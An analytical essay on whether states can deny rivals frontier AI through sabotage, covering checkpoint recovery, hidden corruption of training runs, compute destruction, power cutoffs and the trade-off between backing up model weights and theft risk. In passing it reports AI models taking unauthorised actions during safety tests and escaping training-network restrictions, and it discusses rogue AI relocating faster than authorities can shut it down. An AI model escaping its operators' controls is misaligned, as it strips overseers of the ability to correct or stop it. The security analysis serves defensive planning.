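Of the 94 days lost in the original example, 90 come from the slower cluster and only four from lost progress. Saving checkpoints every hour instead of every day would shorten the delay by just under four days. If the developer had a second cluster as fast as the first, the delay would shrink to one day, plus the time needed to get started. If its best replacement were ten times slower, the delay would be 280 days. Once a recent checkpoint is off-site, the attack mainly removes compute, so an attacker who wants a long delay also has to reach the machines that could take over.

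The developer may also have quicker options than finishing the original plan. The day-59 checkpoint is already a working model, and a shortened final stretch of training might make it good enough for some purposes, perhaps including the one the developer's rival feared.

### Abecassis on going back to the last good version

Abecassis doubts that covert sabotage of a training run, the first step that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) envisage, can amount to denial. He argues that developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they will probably notice interference long before the run is complete. Even if they don't spot the damage immediately, they can start again or return to the last version they know to be good, so they lose some progress at most.

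Abecassis expects much the same of attacks on hardware. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may be of different makes, in different places and under different operators, and staff who notice an attack spreading can switch off the power. Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. He has not yet seen a game in which even unrestricted sabotage stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small. Such games are also better evidence of what the players and organisers think sabotage can do than of what it would do.

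In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar view of physical strikes, because a developer can rebuild data centers and move training to other facilities. The delay formula supports all three writers where the damage is obvious, but it covers only one attack. An attacker could keep extending the delay by destroying each replacement cluster, but that would be a continuing war, with the risks of escalation that limited sabotage was meant to avoid.

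Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival for good. The rival has to spend resources on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and the threat may steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it ignores every warning and hardens its project anyway, other states learn something about its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way of applying pressure, but it concedes most of what Abecassis says about denial, unless the attacker only wanted a delay. Abecassis thinks a delay won't make a state give up if it hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will.

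### Corruption that the developer notices late

The last good version of the model is easy to identify after a missile strike but much harder to identify if someone has quietly corrupted the training run, because every checkpoint saved since the corruption began contains the damage. Storing copies offline or far away does not help, because those copies contain the damage too. In the terms used for finished weights, this is a common-cause failure.

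Suppose that corruption begins on day 20 of the same 90-day run and the developer discovers it on day 60, with all its machines intact. The developer loses 41 days if it has a clean checkpoint from day 19, or 60 if its oldest checkpoint dates from day 50 and it has to start again. The time spent investigating adds to either figure. If a strike destroyed the whole cluster instead, a developer with a day-old checkpoint and an equally fast replacement would lose only about a day.

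How long a developer keeps its checkpoints therefore matters as much as how often it makes them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping the last three and deleting older ones automatically. If a developer saves one every five to ten minutes, those three cover less than half an hour, which is enough to recover from a broken chip but not from corruption that goes unnoticed for a week. A longer archive costs very little compared with the training run. Ninety daily checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at 14 terabytes each, take up 1,260 terabytes, which fits on 63 drives of 20 terabytes.

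Even accidental corruption can take a long time to trace. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions in a run on about 32,000 chips to numerical errors or silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without reporting a fault. Investigations took from several hours to several days and traced the problem to seven machines. In one case the damage was confined to 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion. Meta's engineers now run identical training on different machines and look for any whose results differ. This is a good way to find faulty hardware, but they did not design it to catch an intelligent adversary trying to stay hidden.

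Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which plants hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because ordinary monitoring and capability tests reveal a drop in performance. Some kinds of subversion are much harder to find, since the model may perform normally in tests. Their view of sabotage supports Abecassis, who mainly had that kind of attack in mind. A rival that only wants the model to fail has to cause enough damage to matter, and damage of that size tends to be noticed. Banerjee and Aarne also think states are unlikely to invest in such sabotage at present, though they expect the incentive to grow as AI becomes central to weapons.

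Subversion leaves the developer with a capable model that it cannot trust, even if it still has every copy of the weights. Delaney notes that an attacker might achieve this just by claiming to have tampered with a run. The state might then hesitate to use its own AI for sensitive military work, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. Such a claim is easy to make, and the attacker could make it after training has ended, when there is no longer a run to interrupt.

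Hidden corruption is a difficult basis for a policy of deterrence. An attack deters nobody while it remains secret, and revealing it sends the developer looking for its last clean checkpoint. False claims of corruption would also become less credible if inspections kept finding nothing. The developer's main weakness is that protections against checkpoint corruption are immature. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing security standards do not adequately cover checkpoint integrity. It advises operators to plan for slow recoveries and for intruders who go unnoticed for a long time. Even after returning to a clean checkpoint, the developer has to find and remove any cause in the training data or software before resuming training, or the same corruption may return.

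### When training ends

Pre-training already produces a valuable base model, which post-training then refines. If developers store that model off-site, an attack during a later stage cannot force them to start over. The calculations so far do not account for this, because they treat training as one run with a definite last day.

Suppose a 30-day stage of reinforcement learning follows the 90 days of pre-training, and a strike comes halfway through it, on day 105. The replacement cluster is again four times slower. With nothing off-site, the developer repeats both stages and finishes 465 days late. With only the base model off-site, it repeats the reinforcement learning and finishes 105 days late. A day-old off-site checkpoint reduces the delay to 49 days.

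Reinforcement learning may also leave less uncopied data exposed to an attack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a design in which one cluster generates answers, another scores them, and a third adjusts the weights. Only the third holds progress that a checkpoint has to preserve. The other two can restart in under a minute by reloading the weights, if they have working chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made unplanned pauses in training in 2026, showing that developers can interrupt this stage. After AI models had taken unauthorised actions online during safety tests, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, it then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold, and still expected to release new models soon. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several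 weeks (Nolan, 2026). In September, after another model got around the network restrictions on its training environment, OpenAI decided to begin a new run rather than restart the affected one, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It presumably still had an earlier model to start from. These pauses were voluntary and left the hardware intact, so they are weak evidence of how well a company would recover from a strike, but one that can abandon a run by choice can probably survive losing one to an attacker.

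"The end of training" could therefore mean the day the base model is complete, the day reinforcement learning finishes, or some later date. Abecassis points out that a model's capabilities can improve considerably after its main training, through further training or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Its developers cannot fully predict the result, and a foreign government trying to time an attack would know even less. By the time it had evidence that a model was dangerous, the base model might have been in a vault for months.

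Training may eventually become continuous. If a developer keeps improving the same model and stores a copy off-site every day, an attack can destroy at most a day's improvement. The attacker can still slow later progress by destroying compute.

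## What a surviving copy is worth without the computers to run it

The owner of a surviving copy needs chips, electricity and cooling to run it, and an attacker can destroy these after training as well as before. This is the strongest objection to the claim that the window for denial closes when training ends. One can accept that a copy will survive and still reject premise 2, that one surviving copy restores the capability. Delaney notes that compute is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, and that China may have too little of it to compete with the United States even with the same models. A country that kept its own weights but lost its data centers would have the same problem.

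The strength of the objection depends on the capability. A model needs little hardware to break into one company's network but a great deal to do the work of a million scientists.

### What it takes to run a model

The minimum hardware depends on memory, because the chips have to hold all the weights plus some working space for each task. A one-terabyte model just fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 in total. Eight of the newer B300 chips, at 288 gigabytes each, can hold the same model with more than half their memory free. A server like this draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply.

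One server can work on many tasks at once, and the number depends on the model, the chips and the speed each task requires. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the recorded work of coding agents (AI systems that carry out a job over many steps) and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, did far better than the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. An owner forced to use older machines would therefore lose more output than the number of chips suggests.

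Suppose one server runs 40 agents. A team of 40 AI hackers working around the clock would then need one server. A workforce of 100,000 AI researchers would need 2,500 servers, or 20,000 chips, and at least 25 megawatts. It would also need chips for its experiments, possibly many more than it needs to run the researchers themselves.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how large a workforce the world's hardware could support. They start from projected shipments, from 2025 through 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production. Running day and night, the most capable agents on that hardware could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since each agent would work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, this equals 33 million to 167 million agents. The estimate doesn't account for the quality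 of the work.

### Losing 90% or 99% of compute

If all chips are alike, a tenth of them can do a tenth of the work. The table scales Li and Bye's range this way for two owners. One is the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The other has 10%, which is about the share of China or of a single leading American developer. The figures are in full-time workers' hours, on the generous assumption that every chip runs agents.

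| Compute remaining | United States (72% of world compute) | Owner with 10% of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 101–504 million workers | 14–70 million workers |
| 10% | 10–50 million | 1.4–7 million |
| 1% | 1–5 million | 140,000–700,000 |

A single cyber operation is possible in every row of the table. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It derived them from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. A complete operation involves more than one such attack, but even an owner that had lost 99% of its compute could still build a great many.

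A research programme would shrink but survive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of that is $400 million, slightly less than the $433 million the company spent in 2023, when it was already training and selling its own models. With 1% of its current compute, Anthropic would have roughly its 2023 budget, with better chips and a much better model to help with the research. It could still do useful work, but it would fall behind any competitor that had lost no compute.

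An economy that depended on AI labour would suffer most. After losing 90% of its chips, it could not run nine in ten of its AI tasks. It would also have little spare capacity to make up the difference, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. A government would probably ration the remaining chips and put military work and research first. Developers would then lose most of the customers whose payments might have bought replacement chips.

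Premise 3, that denial requires removing the capability, therefore holds only for some attackers. A state that fears its rival's AI-driven economy, or an intelligence recursion that needs huge numbers of AI researchers, can get much of what it wants by destroying compute, until the rival replaces it. Destroying compute does very little for a state that fears a cyberweapon or a new pathogen, because a few surviving servers might be enough to design one.

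### Where the compute is

Ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But each of these companies has many sites, and AI developers often rent the chips they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from several cloud providers. It also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

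A developer that lost its data centers might therefore use someone else's. Suppose OpenAI used 12% of the world's compute, all of it in the United States, and an attack destroyed all of OpenAI's chips. The country would still have about 60% of the world's total, five times what OpenAI had lost. Those chips would be busy with other work, but the government could requisition them in an emergency. An attacker would have to destroy 86% of American compute to reduce the United States to China's current share.

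A Chinese developer has much less other compute to run a surviving copy on, because all of China has about as much compute as OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain. Stewart also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, so China may have more chips than the import figures show. Even so, the compute objection is much stronger when China is the target. Delaney analyzes a Chinese attack on the United States, which is the harder case for an attacker.

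### Why one blow is not enough

The main reply to the compute objection is that far more places can run a model than can train one, because the servers that run it do not have to work together. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) describes the sites that could run a system as "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have produced it. The 2,500 servers in the earlier example could be split evenly among fifty buildings, and the fifty servers in each would draw less than a megawatt.

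Smaller models can run in even more places. Epoch AI finds that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. The model in the vault is not one of these and still needs its eight-chip server. But the owner of a large model can use its outputs to train a small one, which would have some of the large model's ability and run on hardware that no attacker could track down.

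The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show how much damage a few hits can do and why an attacker has to keep striking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, Amazon expected repairs to take several months. An uneasy truce made it risky to begin them, and a chip shortage threatened to slow them further. An outage of that length could come close to meeting Delaney's six-month test, which supports the compute objection. Yet both regions kept running in part, and customers with remote backups could move elsewhere. Iran struck the Bahrain site again weeks after the first attack, and the last reported strike came in early April. By then, Iran had disabled particular data centers but had not shut down Amazon's service.

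New chips would also replace lost ones. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Suppose an owner whose capacity had been growing at these rates lost every chip it had, but kept receiving new ones as if nothing had happened. It would regain its capacity to run agents in about five and a half months and its raw compute in about nine. This assumes that it has buildings and power for the new chips and the attacker leaves the supply chain alone. An attacker that wanted the damage to last would also have to block deliveries or destroy chip factories, some of which might be in third countries.

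### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, even though one substation can supply an entire data center. They place cutting the power last among six responses, after monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, having the data center's operator shut down the facility, and disconnecting it from networks. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site.

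A foreign attacker does not need a court order, so the legal findings don't apply in a war. The physical obstacles matter in both cases. Someone has to find out where the system is running, and data centers have backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost grid power. The US government has relied on this backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators and leave grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

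Many sites store only enough generator fuel for a few days. A blackout could therefore shut them down if it outlasted that fuel, but the attacker would have to keep the grid down and stop fuel deliveries. Homes and hospitals would lose power along with the AI, which takes the attack well beyond denial and into punishment.

Colgan and colleagues caution that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an AI agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than the authorities can detect it and order the shutdown. A state with off-site copies and spare servers has much the same advantage, although its engineers have to move the AI. Proposals to strike the data centers that run a rival's AI would therefore commit the attacker to continuing the campaign for as long as it wants to deny the rival that AI.

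### How long a stored model keeps its value

An attacker that can keep a model idle for a year may not need to destroy it, because models go out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

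A stored model keeps all its ability and costs the same to run on the same chips. But after a year at the 13-fold rate, a competitor can buy the same performance for a thirteenth of the price. Suppose the owner has also lost 90% of its compute, while the competitor has lost none and has kept up with the latest models. The competitor could then do 130 times as much work as the owner at the old model's level of performance.

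That figure is probably too high. It assumes that prices fell only because newer models need less compute, whereas Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may also charge a premium at first and then lose it to competition. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds a much slower decline. Its index of AI companies' posted prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half, which would make the competitor's advantage about 21-fold. Zhu also finds that the price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. The index is fragile, however, because leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed its rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year.

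Roodman and Bye's 13-fold yearly decline is in the cost of using a model, and the cost of retraining a lost one may not fall as fast. Developers can make a model cheaper to use by training a small one for longer until it matches a larger one, which may save nothing on training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), offers a better guide to retraining. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a repeat run two years later would need an eighth of the original compute, whereas two years of 13-fold declines would suggest a 169th.

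These rates give a rough idea of what a backup is worth. Suppose a state loses 90% of its compute and every copy of a model that took 90 days to train. If it retrains with the methods available a year after the original run, it needs about 35% of the original compute, and the job takes 318 days on its remaining hardware. With the methods available after two years, retraining takes 113 days. A surviving copy would save all that time, but the saving shrinks as methods improve. If open models continue to trail the frontier by a year or so, the state might by then be able to download one of similar ability instead of retraining.

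A backup is therefore worth most in the first months after training, which is also when a rival is likely to fear the model most. These rates come from a period when the industry was growing very fast. If both sides lost data centers or chip factories in a long war, progress would slow and an old model would stay useful longer.

### What else a project needs to survive

A state that only wants to run its surviving model needs chips, power, a complete and tested backup, and a few competent engineers. To develop the next model, it also needs training code, data, research staff and what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights (the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems).

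The code and much of the data are easy to back up. At about four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of training text take up 80 terabytes, which fits on four large drives. Insights are harder to collect because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write, they "resist centralization", scattered across developers' hard drives, internal documents, messages and the minds of staff. RAND is concerned about theft, since a spy can pick up an insight from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. But insights spread this widely are also hard to destroy, and an attack on data centers would leave most of them untouched. The weights also preserve some insights. According to the RAND report, access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it.

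A team that loses its weights but keeps its people, code and data can train another model once it has enough chips. If a state keeps the weights but loses the team, it can still use the model but may struggle to produce a better one. In a long contest, the team could easily be more valuable than the weights, and premise 2 leaves out the team.

Protecting insights from spies could make them easier to destroy. The RAND report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means keeping each insight in fewer places and letting fewer people know the whole method. If only five people at a company understood how to train its best model, a foreign intelligence service would have fewer people to recruit, but losing those five could set the company back further than losing a data center.

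## Why more copies make theft easier, and how split keys help

Copying the weights creates the same conflict between secrecy and survival. The model survives as long as one copy does, but the owner has to protect every copy from theft, because a thief who gets one has the whole model.

Suppose that in a given year a thief has a chance t of getting the copy at any one site, independently of the other sites. The chance of failing at all n sites is (1 − t) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of succeeding somewhere is:

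P(some copy stolen) = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

The table sets this, for t = 1%, beside the earlier chance of total destruction at d = 0.9 with no common-cause failure.

| Sites | Chance that an attack destroys every copy | Chance that a thief gets a copy within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 63% |

The destruction figures apply only if there is an attack, but a thief can try every year. If the chance of an attack is 5% a year, keeping 50 sites instead of three lowers the owner's yearly chance of losing the model by 3.6 percentage points and raises its yearly chance of theft by more than 36 percentage points. An owner that considered the two outcomes equally bad would do best with a single site, or with about 25 if it were certain of an attack within the year.

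An owner can replace a destroyed copy from a surviving one but cannot make a stolen model secret again. Over five years, the chance of theft is 14% with copies at three sites and 92% with copies at fifty. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice.

When sites are independent, the owner is less likely to lose every copy but more likely to have one stolen. If all fifty sites had identical defences, and a method that worked at one always worked at the rest, the thief's chance of getting a copy would be 1% instead of 39%. Running different systems at different sites would have helped Maersk, but it also gives a thief more kinds of mistake to look for.

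Some sites will also be less secure than others. If an owner with three sites at t = 1% adds a fourth at 20%, the total chance of theft rises from 3% to 22%. RAND's 38 routes to stealing weights include neglected copies, such as backups the security team doesn't know about, checkpoints left over from training, and a researcher's temporary copy. Its examples from other fields include an attack on Uber that exploited database backups in a less secure environment, and a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped an unencrypted USB drive in the street. The drive contained details of security patrols.

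Hiding a drive in a safe greatly helps the weights survive, but it makes theft harder in some ways and easier in others. A hacker cannot reach the drive over a network, and a burglar has to find it first. However, the employee who hid it knows where it is, and it probably has few guards or cameras because they would draw attention to it.

### What security guidance requires

RAND favours keeping few copies of a model's weights. Its report covers only theft, not the protection of a model's availability, so it does not cover the danger of having too few copies. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each level should usually stop.

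| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures that affect copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep weights inside the organisation and encrypt them where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Hold all copies on a limited number of controlled, monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few centrally managed locations; let at most 20 people make copies |
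| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolate the storage physically; limit outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Cut the storage off from outside networks completely; allow no way to retrieve a lost key |

The limit on outgoing data conflicts most directly with backup. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting all the data that leaves the protected system in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, that is 78 gigabytes a year, or about 2.5 kilobytes a second. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to take the file. RAND advises a large safety margin, because a compressed version or only part of the model might be enough for a thief. If a tenth of the data were enough, the theft would take two years. The owner's backup would also take 20 years at this rate, compared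 with 21 minutes at ten gigabits a second, so someone has to carry it out on a drive.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the top security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect states to want either to acquire the most capable models or to stop rivals from having them, so they list availability as a goal alongside confidentiality and integrity.

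Most of the draft's detailed measures protect confidentiality. Systems with direct access to the weights belong in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves in different places but may not network them together. Any transfer too large for the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, and two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. It contains no controls for contingency planning, the part of the underlying American catalogue that deals with backups, though the complete version will build on government baselines that include such controls.

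These rules still permit off-site backups, and a drive that arrives by courier is already offline. The rules make it harder to back up a model in training, because its checkpoints are larger and soon out of date. If couriers left once a week instead of once a day, the newest off-site checkpoint could be seven days old when a strike came. With a replacement cluster four times slower, the developer would then need 28 days to redo the lost work instead of four.

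Checkpoints are a particular worry because, as the Foundation for American Innovation observes, developers use them to recover a long training run, but each is also a portable copy of the model. It advises operators to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong access controls. A thief may prefer a late checkpoint to the finished weights because it includes the optimizer's running averages, so the thief could continue the training as well as run the model. The archive of ninety daily checkpoints that protects a developer against hidden corruption also holds ninety versions of the model, and a thief needs only one of the last few.

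### Where the laboratories stand

Current best practice at leading developers falls short of the top level and, on the default path, will probably still do so when AI systems can automate AI research, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo, who led the RAND study, judges in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo wants the American government to help build one, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

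The company commitments that Nevo reviewed, which may since have changed, were much lower. Google DeepMind planned to apply SL2 to models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

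Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy continues those protections and requires security against insiders. The policy also recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

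That recommendation is weaker than a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, still lists its recommendations for the industry separately from its own roadmap. Zvi would expect the company to aim for at least the standard it wants everyone to meet, but doubts that the policy will lead it to. NIST, the American standards agency, is developing security controls for AI systems that cover model weights.

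Nevo gives two reasons why companies underinvest in security. They bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system, and they lose ground if they spend heavily on security when their competitors don't. The first reason also affects how many copies a company keeps, because losing its own model hurts the company itself, while much of the harm from theft by a hostile state falls on other people. A company left to itself will therefore tend to keep more copies, with weaker protection, than its government would like.

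It is hard to say what this implies for t, because the experts RAND interviewed agreed on the lower security levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, t is far above 1% for the attackers who matter here.

### Encrypting the copies and splitting the key

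Encryption lets an owner keep many copies without giving a thief many chances at a usable model. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with a key of at least 256 bits. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys of that length, far too many to try. Without the right key, the file looks like random noise, so a thief who takes an encrypted copy from one of fifty sites cannot run it.

The owner now has to protect the key, and extra copies of it make theft easier, just as they do for the weights. If the only copy of the key is lost, every encrypted copy of the model becomes useless. RAND's ban on key retrieval at SL5 prevents thieves from exploiting a recovery mechanism, but it also makes this loss permanent.

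Shamir (1979) described this dilemma in *How to Share a Secret*. Keeping a key in one well-guarded place is most secure but "highly unreliable", because a single breakdown, death or act of sabotage can make the information inaccessible. Keeping several copies increases the danger of break-ins, betrayal and human error. Shamir proposed dividing the key into n shares so that any k of them restore it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

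The method for k = 3 uses a parabola. If the secret is 5, the owner picks a random parabola whose value at x = 0 is 5, such as 5 + 2x + 3x², and gives each holder one point on it. The first gets 10 (the value at x = 1), the second gets 21 (at x = 2), the third gets 38 (at x = 3), and so on.

Any three holders can recover the secret. For the first three, the gaps between the values are 11 and 17. The gaps in a parabola grow by the same amount at each step, here 6, so the gap before 11 must be 5 and the value at x = 0 must be 10 − 5 = 5. Two holders who know only 10 and 21 can't determine the secret, because for any possible secret, some parabola passes through it and both their points. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to those two holders.

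Each share is about the same size as the secret, so splitting the weights file itself into nine shares would produce nine files about as large as the original. A share of a 256-bit key, by contrast, fits on a slip of paper.

Suppose an owner makes nine key shares, any three of which restore the key. A thief has a 10% chance of getting each share, and an attack has a 50% chance of destroying each, all independently. The thief gets at least three shares about 5% of the time. The owner loses the key if fewer than three shares survive, which happens about 9% of the time. The table compares this with other arrangements.

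| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that an attack destroys the key |
|---|---|---|
| One complete key | 10% | 50% |
| Nine complete keys | 61% | 0.2% |
| Nine shares, any two restore it | 23% | 2% |
| Nine shares, any three restore it | 5% | 9% |
| Nine shares, any five restore it | 0.1% | 50% |
| Eighteen shares, any six restore it | 0.6% | 5% |

The 3-of-9 scheme has a lower risk of both theft and loss than a single key. Doubling it to 6-of-18 lowers both risks again, which adding complete copies can never do. Shamir suggested requiring just over half the shares, as in the 5-of-9 scheme. That scheme still works if a thief gets four shares or four are destroyed, but it is a poor choice for an owner who expects to lose half of them in a war.

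Shamir also showed how to issue new shares without changing the key. Old and new shares do not work together, so a thief has to collect enough shares from the same set. If the thief has a 10% chance of stealing each share in a given year, the chance of collecting three of nine within five years is 79% if the shares never change, but 24% if the owner replaces them every year. Holders have to destroy their old shares for this to work.

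These figures depend on the shares being independent. If all nine holders used the same storage device and there was a 5% chance that a thief knew a flaw in it, the chance of theft would rise from 5% to 10%. A list of the holders' names would help both a thief and an attacker who wanted to destroy the key. The owner also has to decide how much power to give any one person. Shamir describes a version in which a company's president receives three shares and can act alone, but this would not protect against a disloyal president. After the attack, at least three holders have to be able to reach one another or a common meeting place.

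### Keys are small, and weights in use are exposed

A key's small size makes it easy to steal as well as easy to hide. At the limit of 2.5 kilobytes a second, stealing Kimi K3's weights would take 20 years, but stealing a 32-byte key would take about a hundredth of a second. Side-channel attacks, which pick up electrical signals, sounds or other traces that a computer gives off as it works, can also steal a key, although RAND reports that many experts consider them too slow to steal a whole set of weights. Researchers have used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room where the computer was running.

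Handing out encrypted copies freely would therefore be unwise. A thief can take one today and wait years for a chance to steal the key. Even if the owner has since encrypted its own copies with a new key, the old key will still open the stolen one. If the encrypted copies are guarded as well as the key, a thief has to steal both.

Suppose three sites run the model and another 47 hold only encrypted drives, with the same d and t as before and a 3-of-9 key. A thief has to take a decrypted copy from a running site or get both an encrypted copy and the key, and the chance of this is about 5% a year. An attack has about a 7% chance of eliminating the model, which requires destroying all three running sites and either the key or every encrypted copy. With a 6-of-18 key, the chance of theft is 3% and the chance of destruction is 4%. By comparison, fifty unencrypted copies have a 39% chance of theft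 and a 0.5% chance of destruction, while three unencrypted copies have a 3% chance of theft and a 73% chance of destruction. These results assume that stealing the file and stealing the key are independent, which an insider could easily make false.

Most of the remaining risk of theft comes from the three sites that run the model. Chips cannot yet run a large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the weights have to be decrypted wherever the model runs. Splitting a key therefore protects the reserve copies much more than the copies the company uses every day.

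The main technical hope for protecting working copies is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware holds the key, decrypts the weights internally and runs only approved code. An operator with full control of the rest of the server should then see the model's answers but never its weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Commercial designs did not account for physical attacks, and part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the server's main processor. Because new security features take years to design into a chip, Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to press manufacturers for them now.

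The number of running sites depends mainly on how the owner uses the model. A company that sells access around the world needs many. But Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling it. Such a model could run at a few sites under strict control, with encrypted backups stored elsewhere. It is also the kind of model a rival would most want to destroy or steal.

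### Stealing a model instead of destroying it

A rival that cannot destroy a model may be able to copy it. Wildeford and Delaney give this as one reason to doubt that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the world. Today's models are files, and they think China could very likely steal an American one if it wanted to. China could then stay competitive even if its own AI industry could not keep up. Wildeford and Delaney add that large advances in AI-assisted hacking or defence could change this.

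A finished model stored in fifty places is nearly impossible to destroy, but a thief can keep trying to steal it for as long as it is worth having. Because the owner may not notice a theft, it is also less likely to start a war than a missile strike on a data center.

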